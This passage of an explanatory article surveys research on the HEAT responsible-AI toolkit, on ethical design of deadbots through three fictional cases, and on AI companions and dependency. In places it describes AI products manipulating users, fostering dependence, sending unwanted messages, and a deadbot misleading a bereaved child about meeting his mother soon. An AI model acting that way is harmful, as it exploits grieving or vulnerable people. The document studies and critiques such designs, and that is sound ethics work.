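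At the start of the project's second year, Accenture, a global consultancy, acquired Ammagamma. The teams had to decide whether a free toolkit still made sense as part of a business that sells advice on responsible AI. They kept the main version free, and Accenture planned to charge clients for setting up customised private copies. Hollanek and colleagues advise other academics to discuss the possibility of a takeover before signing an agreement with a company.

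### Testing and uptake

In August and September 2024 the team tried HEAT with 74 people in three groups: three executives at a small AI company, 17 employees of a multinational telecommunications company who worked on AI, data protection or law, and 54 AI ethics practitioners on a master's programme. Participants found HEAT easy to navigate and similar to the software they used to manage products. Some wanted it as a plug-in for their existing software.

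Several also asked whether completing every task would make them fully compliant. The team added a page explaining what users could expect from HEAT. The question shows how hard it is to avoid box-ticking, even for people who had just heard an introduction to the toolkit.

The sessions tested whether people could use HEAT and how it might fit into their work, but not whether it leads to better products. The paper gives no success rates or comparison with another toolkit, and nearly three quarters of the participants were already working on AI ethics. The paper lists testing on real projects as a priority for future work.

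There is little evidence that companies have adopted HEAT. Its makers said in 2025 that it was "already in use" but gave no number of users, and there appears to be no public, independent account of a company using it. Low uptake would be normal for the field. In *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, Sadek, Kallina and colleagues (2024) found that guidelines for responsible AI were failing to affect practice, partly because they were too abstract and success was hard to measure. HEAT's step-by-step tasks address the abstraction, but they don't give companies a way to measure whether their products have become fairer.

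The EU has postponed a legal deadline that could have given companies a stronger reason to try HEAT. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU's high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Hiring tools would otherwise have faced these duties from August 2026.

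The delay gives the imaginary hiring company more time to talk to applicants and reconsider whether it needs AI at all. It also makes the exercise easier to put off until late 2027, when the program may already be on sale and much harder to abandon. In the meantime, Accenture is mainly responsible for keeping HEAT in line with the amended law, and the authors acknowledge that the company could neglect or abandon the free version if it sees no measurable benefit.

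## Deadbots and AI companions

Most deadbots fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, so HEAT isn't aimed at their makers. Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe point out in *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* (2026) that the makers of most deadbots have only limited transparency duties under the Act. Hollanek had already written recommendations for these companies with Nowaczyk-Basińska, who studies how technology shapes the experience of death and grief.

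*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) opens with Project December, a website where people pay a small fee to exchange messages with a simulation of anyone, including the dead. In 2021 the press reported that a man had used it to talk to a simulation of his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. OpenAI, whose GPT-3 model the site used, reportedly cut off its access for breaking safety rules. Project December later returned with its own technology. OpenAI's policy allowed simulations of private individuals only with the person's consent or a clear label. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska knew of no other policy document that dealt with simulating the dead, even indirectly.

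### Three roles and a method

With most products, a company designs for the person who will use them. A deadbot also depends on someone who will never use it, so Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska distinguish three roles:

- **Data donor:** the person whose messages, recordings and other data make the deadbot, with or without that person's agreement.
- **Data recipient:** the person who holds this material after the death, often because the donor sent it to them.
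- **Service interactant:** the person who is supposed to talk to the deadbot.

One person can be both recipient and interactant, such as a widow who uploads her husband's texts so that she can talk to a simulation of him. If she makes the deadbot for her son, he is the interactant, and he may want something different from what either parent wanted.

The authors explored such conflicts through design fiction, a kind of speculative design that puts invented products into stories about their users. They invented three companies, each with a slogan and a source of income, and Hollanek produced realistic images of a website, a Facebook advertisement and a phone screen full of notifications. All three products were already technically possible and legal. The method can show how an ordinary business decision might hurt someone, but the cases don't measure any harm because the people and events are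 invented.

### MaNana, Paren't and Stay

"Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars" (2024) describes a fictional service, MaNana, that makes deadbots of grandparents for companionship and entertainment. Bianca still misses her grandmother Laura, who died seven years ago. She can't afford the paid version at fifty euros a month, so she uploads Laura's messages to the free one, which shows advertisements after a trial period. When she calls the deadbot while cooking Laura's carbonara, it recommends ordering the dish from a delivery service. Bianca feels that she has disrespected her grandmother and would like to say goodbye properly, but MaNana lets her delete only her account, not the deadbot.

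Laura can't be distressed by any of this, so Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska describe the harm to her as a loss of dignity, which they think people can suffer after death. They acknowledge that critics find the concept of dignity vague. They recommend that companies plan a respectful way to "retire" deadbots, both on request and automatically after a long period without use. Google, for comparison, deletes accounts after at least two years of inactivity. None of their recommendations bans advertising through a deadbot, even though that was what upset Bianca.

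Paren't is for bereaved children. Anna, who is dying of a rare illness, trains a deadbot of herself for her eight-year-old son, Sam. After the funeral, Sam's father tells him he can chat with her online whenever he wants. When Sam refers to his mother in the past tense, the deadbot corrects him, and it later describes how they will soon meet in person. Sam is confused, but his father doesn't notice.

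The paper makes two recommendations based on this case. The first is "meaningful transparency", which builds on Hollanek's 2020 article but is much more specific. Companies should explain the risks before the first conversation, much as broadcasters warn viewers with photosensitive epilepsy, and make sure users don't think the deadbot is conscious. They should consult psychologists and psychiatrists about the warnings. The second is to restrict deadbots to adults, since a warning would do little for an eight-year-old.

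The paper cites Sherry Turkle's research on children who treated electronic toys as "alive enough" to befriend, and a study suggesting that even very young children believe the mind can survive death. This evidence is indirect, since neither involved deadbots. The paper argues that children should not have access to deadbots as a precaution, because no company can show that its deadbots are harmless to them.

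In the third case, Henry, a sixty-seven-year-old in palliative care, uses a service called Stay to make a deadbot of himself. He secretly names his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, as its users. After the funeral, both receive an email inviting them to talk to it. Simon ignores the invitation and keeps getting reminders, some written by the deadbot. Rebecca finds the conversations comforting at first, then exhausting. She asks the company to switch the deadbot off, but it refuses because Henry has prepaid for twenty years.

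Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose a principle of mutual consent, under which both the donor and the intended user should agree to take part. They also want companies to keep deadbots off social media and to send no notifications outside a dedicated platform. Anyone who changes their mind should have a respectful way out. They mention other researchers' proposal to treat the deletion of a dead person's profile as a community ritual, which could give a family a kind of farewell.

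### Stay under the new rules

If Stay followed all these recommendations, Henry could still make his deadbot, but the company would need to ask Rebecca and Simon whether they wanted to use it. Simon could refuse and hear nothing more. Rebecca could accept after reading about the risks, talk to the deadbot only when she opened the app, and leave when the conversations became too much.

The adults-only rule would work against Henry's main wish, for his grandchildren to know him better. If they were young when he died, they would have to wait until they were eighteen, and by then the company might have deleted the deadbot for lack of use.

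It is also unclear who could have the deadbot deleted. Opting out ends one person's contact with a deadbot, while retirement removes it for everybody. The paper recommends that companies honour retirement requests from the data recipient, described as the person who created the deadbot, but Henry created this one himself. If both siblings stopped using it, the inactivity rule would eventually remove it. But if Simon wanted it gone and Rebecca wanted to keep it, the recommendations wouldn't settle the matter. Stay would also have to change its contracts so that a father's prepayment could not override his children's wishes.

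### Two stricter proposals

Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi had earlier compared digital remains to human remains in a museum, which curators must treat with respect. They argued that companies should not use digital remains solely for profit, and that nobody should re-create a relative or friend without the donor's consent. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska agree that companies should encourage donors to give explicit consent, but think a ban on re-creating people without it would be unworkable, partly because companies would struggle to verify consent.

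Nora Freya Lindemann, who studied how deadbots affect mourners, proposed regulating deadbots as medical devices. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska consider this too restrictive, and too narrow because it covers only deadbots that help people grieve. Their fictional company MaNana, for example, sells companionship to people like Bianca, who has finished grieving. A company could also avoid medical regulation by calling its product entertainment.

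This is a good objection to the category, but Lindemann's proposal has an advantage over warnings because she wants proof that deadbots are safe and effective before they come into wide use, as Spitale and Germani (2025) explain in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*. A company can publish a warning without finding out whether its product hurts anyone. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska treat the lack of evidence as a reason to exclude children, yet they accept warnings for adults, even though they say little is known about adults either. Adults can usually judge risks for themselves, but someone in the first weeks after a death may struggle to do so.

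### How mutual is the consent?

The paper's proposals protect donors less than the phrase "mutual consent" suggests. Because consent is hard to verify, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska suggest that companies prompt the data recipient with questions, such as whether the two ever discussed how the donor would like to be remembered. In practice, only the living could refuse to take part. Bianca could answer no to that question and continue, and MaNana could still build a deadbot of Laura, who died before most people had heard of deadbots and never agreed to become one.

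There is a case for this difference, since Simon is alive and can suffer from unwanted messages, and a strict consent rule would prohibit deadbots of almost everyone who has already died. But it would be more accurate to say that the result requires consent only from the living, along with consideration for the dead.

Verification is also easier in some cases than others. French law lets people leave directives about their digital legacy, according to Kozlovski and colleagues. A company could ask for such a document when someone has died recently, and keep the prompts for people like Laura, who never had a chance to write one.

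Spitale and Germani, two bioethicists in Zurich, adopt a stricter form of mutual consent. They think an ethical deadbot must begin with an informed decision made by the person it imitates while that person was alive. They also read the 2024 paper as requiring at least the next of kin's permission, which it doesn't, though the principle's name makes the misreading understandable.

Spitale and Germani find the three roles useful but incomplete, because the roles identify the people involved without describing the system. Their own scheme has nine dimensions, including the source of the data, how closely the deadbot resembles the person, and how much it does unprompted. The last matters in Stay, where a deadbot that never wrote first would have spared Simon some of the emails. They would also give control of the deadbot to the heirs instead of the company. Rebecca and Simon could then have switched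 off Henry's deadbot together, though this wouldn't help if they disagreed.

Krueger and Osler (2022) are more optimistic about the technology itself. In *Communing with the Dead Online*, they argue that chatbots could help some people maintain "continuing bonds" with the dead, as photographs and saved voicemails already do. They think users generally treat the conversations as a kind of fiction and don't believe the person has returned. They assume that the donor consented, and they largely set aside companies' financial motives, so their argument doesn't cover the problems with MaNana.

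### Research with bereaved people

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be the first study in which bereaved people tried deadbots based on their own relatives and friends. The sixteen participants, aged 22 to 50, each talked to two simulations of the same person, in random order, for about twenty minutes per simulation. One simulation spoke in the first person, as the person who had died, and the other described that person in the third person, like a family archivist.

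A researcher ran both simulations by hand, pasting each message into ChatGPT, checking the answer and sending it through Zoom's chat. Replies usually took 60 to 90 seconds. The researchers had explained this arrangement to the participants and introduced the operator.

Participants generally found the first-person version more vivid and believable. One woman thanked it for keeping her grandmother's promise to visit her after death. However, one participant thought the third-person version was closer to her grandmother, who had tended to talk in monologues. Participants cared more about tone than facts. For one man, a single greeting that his stepfather would never have used spoiled the conversation.

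Several participants treated the archivist as the dead person, calling it "grandma" or "grandpa" straight after it had introduced itself as someone else. This might mean labels have little effect once a conversation starts, or that people were knowingly playing along, as Krueger and Osler would expect. Kozlovski and colleagues warn that disclaimers may not be enough if everything else about a deadbot suggests intimacy. A disclaimer could still help someone decide whether to start using a deadbot.

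Many participants worried about dependence on deadbots, more often for other people than for themselves. The study can't show whether this would happen, because each person took part in only one session and all were willing to try the technology. It also included no children or advertising, so it didn't test the situations in Paren't or MaNana.

Research on AI companions gives some indirect evidence about retiring deadbots. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied Reddit posts by people whose companions had changed or disappeared. People who had chosen to end the relationship showed more closure. This supports giving Rebecca a way to opt out, but it gives less support to automatic deletion, where the company decides. Someone who talks to a simulated parent only on an important anniversary might return to find it deleted.

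Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite the 2024 paper's proposals for retiring deadbots, but describe the wider literature as "largely speculative" or focused on the dead. The paper is largely speculative, and Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska say that each of their recommendations needs further research, including studies with users.

The law is also unsettled. The AI Act prohibits some systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities and cause significant harm, but Kozlovski and colleagues note that it is unclear whether bereavement counts as such a vulnerability. In the UK, no statute protects a dead person's digital data beyond what contracts provide. Companies can therefore ignore most of the 2024 recommendations without clearly breaking the law.

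### Public attention

The paper received worldwide coverage, including in The Times and The Independent, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. When asked in Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital 'ghosts' of the dead?* which case was most dystopian, Nowaczyk-Basińska named Paren't. She also said that no single ethical framework would suit every culture.

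Hollanek returned to the subject in November 2025 in comments to the Polish news agency PAP, which Polskie Radio reported in *Ethicist's warning on 'digital afterlife' tools*. He said the industry was largely unregulated and was conducting a large experiment in an exceptionally sensitive area. Companies operated in the United States, South Korea and increasingly Europe, and charged from cheap subscriptions to tens of thousands of euros. He stressed that nobody can obtain consent from the dead, and that a chatbot can speak in a person's name without their approval. He said people who make their own deadbots gain some control over how others remember them, but their families may react in unexpected ways.

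Hollanek added that users are hard to count because people can also build a deadbot with general-purpose AI tools. This also limits what the 2024 recommendations could achieve, even if every specialist company adopted them. Someone who gives an ordinary chatbot a folder of their mother's messages may never be asked about her wishes or shown a plan for retiring the deadbot.

### From deadbots to AI companions

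In August 2024, three months after the paper appeared, Hollanek and Aisha Sobey held a one-day workshop at Jesus College on "Social AI", conversational AI designed to meet people's social needs. Henry Shevlin, a colleague at the Leverhulme Centre, uses the term in *All too human?* for systems that offer romance, companionship or entertainment. Deadbots are one example, but most AI companions don't imitate a real person, so a donor's consent isn't usually an issue.

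The organisers planned to use "backcasting", according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Social AI*. Participants would imagine bad outcomes in areas such as elder care, mental health and grief, then imagine better ones and work backwards to the policies needed to reach them. Like design fiction, the method uses invented futures, but it lets people with different expertise challenge one another's assumptions. More than fifty experts attended, including technologists and healthcare professionals. The psychologist Simone Schnall spoke about the possible psychological effects of using chatbots for company, according to Cambridge's BMB Lab.

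The resulting report, *AI Companions for Health and Mental Wellbeing* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2025), identifies possible benefits for lonely people, people who can't easily get mental health care, and overburdened health services. It also warns that companions could manipulate users or make them dependent, which might worsen the problems the companions are supposed to solve. The participants made policy recommendations in response to both.

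A later four-week experiment by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gives some support to the concern about dependency. Relationship-seeking AI appealed to people immediately. That appeal declined over time, but signs of attachment grew and people became more likely to want AI companionship in future. Extensive use brought no discernible benefit to their psychosocial health. Attachment was strongest when the AI was only moderately relationship-seeking, so a rule aimed at the most extreme products could miss some of those that people find hardest to give up.

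These results also strengthen the case for the "recurring consent" that Hollanek discussed on The Good Robot. Someone who signs up because a companion is enjoyable may have a different reason for using it a month later, and asking for consent again would give them a chance to notice the change. This would help less if they were already too attached to say no.

American state legislatures introduced around 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). Kozlovski and colleagues observe that the laws on AI companions in California and New York address design features that sustain a relationship with the user, such as emotional prompting. These laws protect only living people, so they might help Rebecca but would not help Laura.

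Hollanek chairs CAPING, a policy group that the AI & Society Institute describes as cross-sector. Neither its membership nor any finished guidelines appear to be public.
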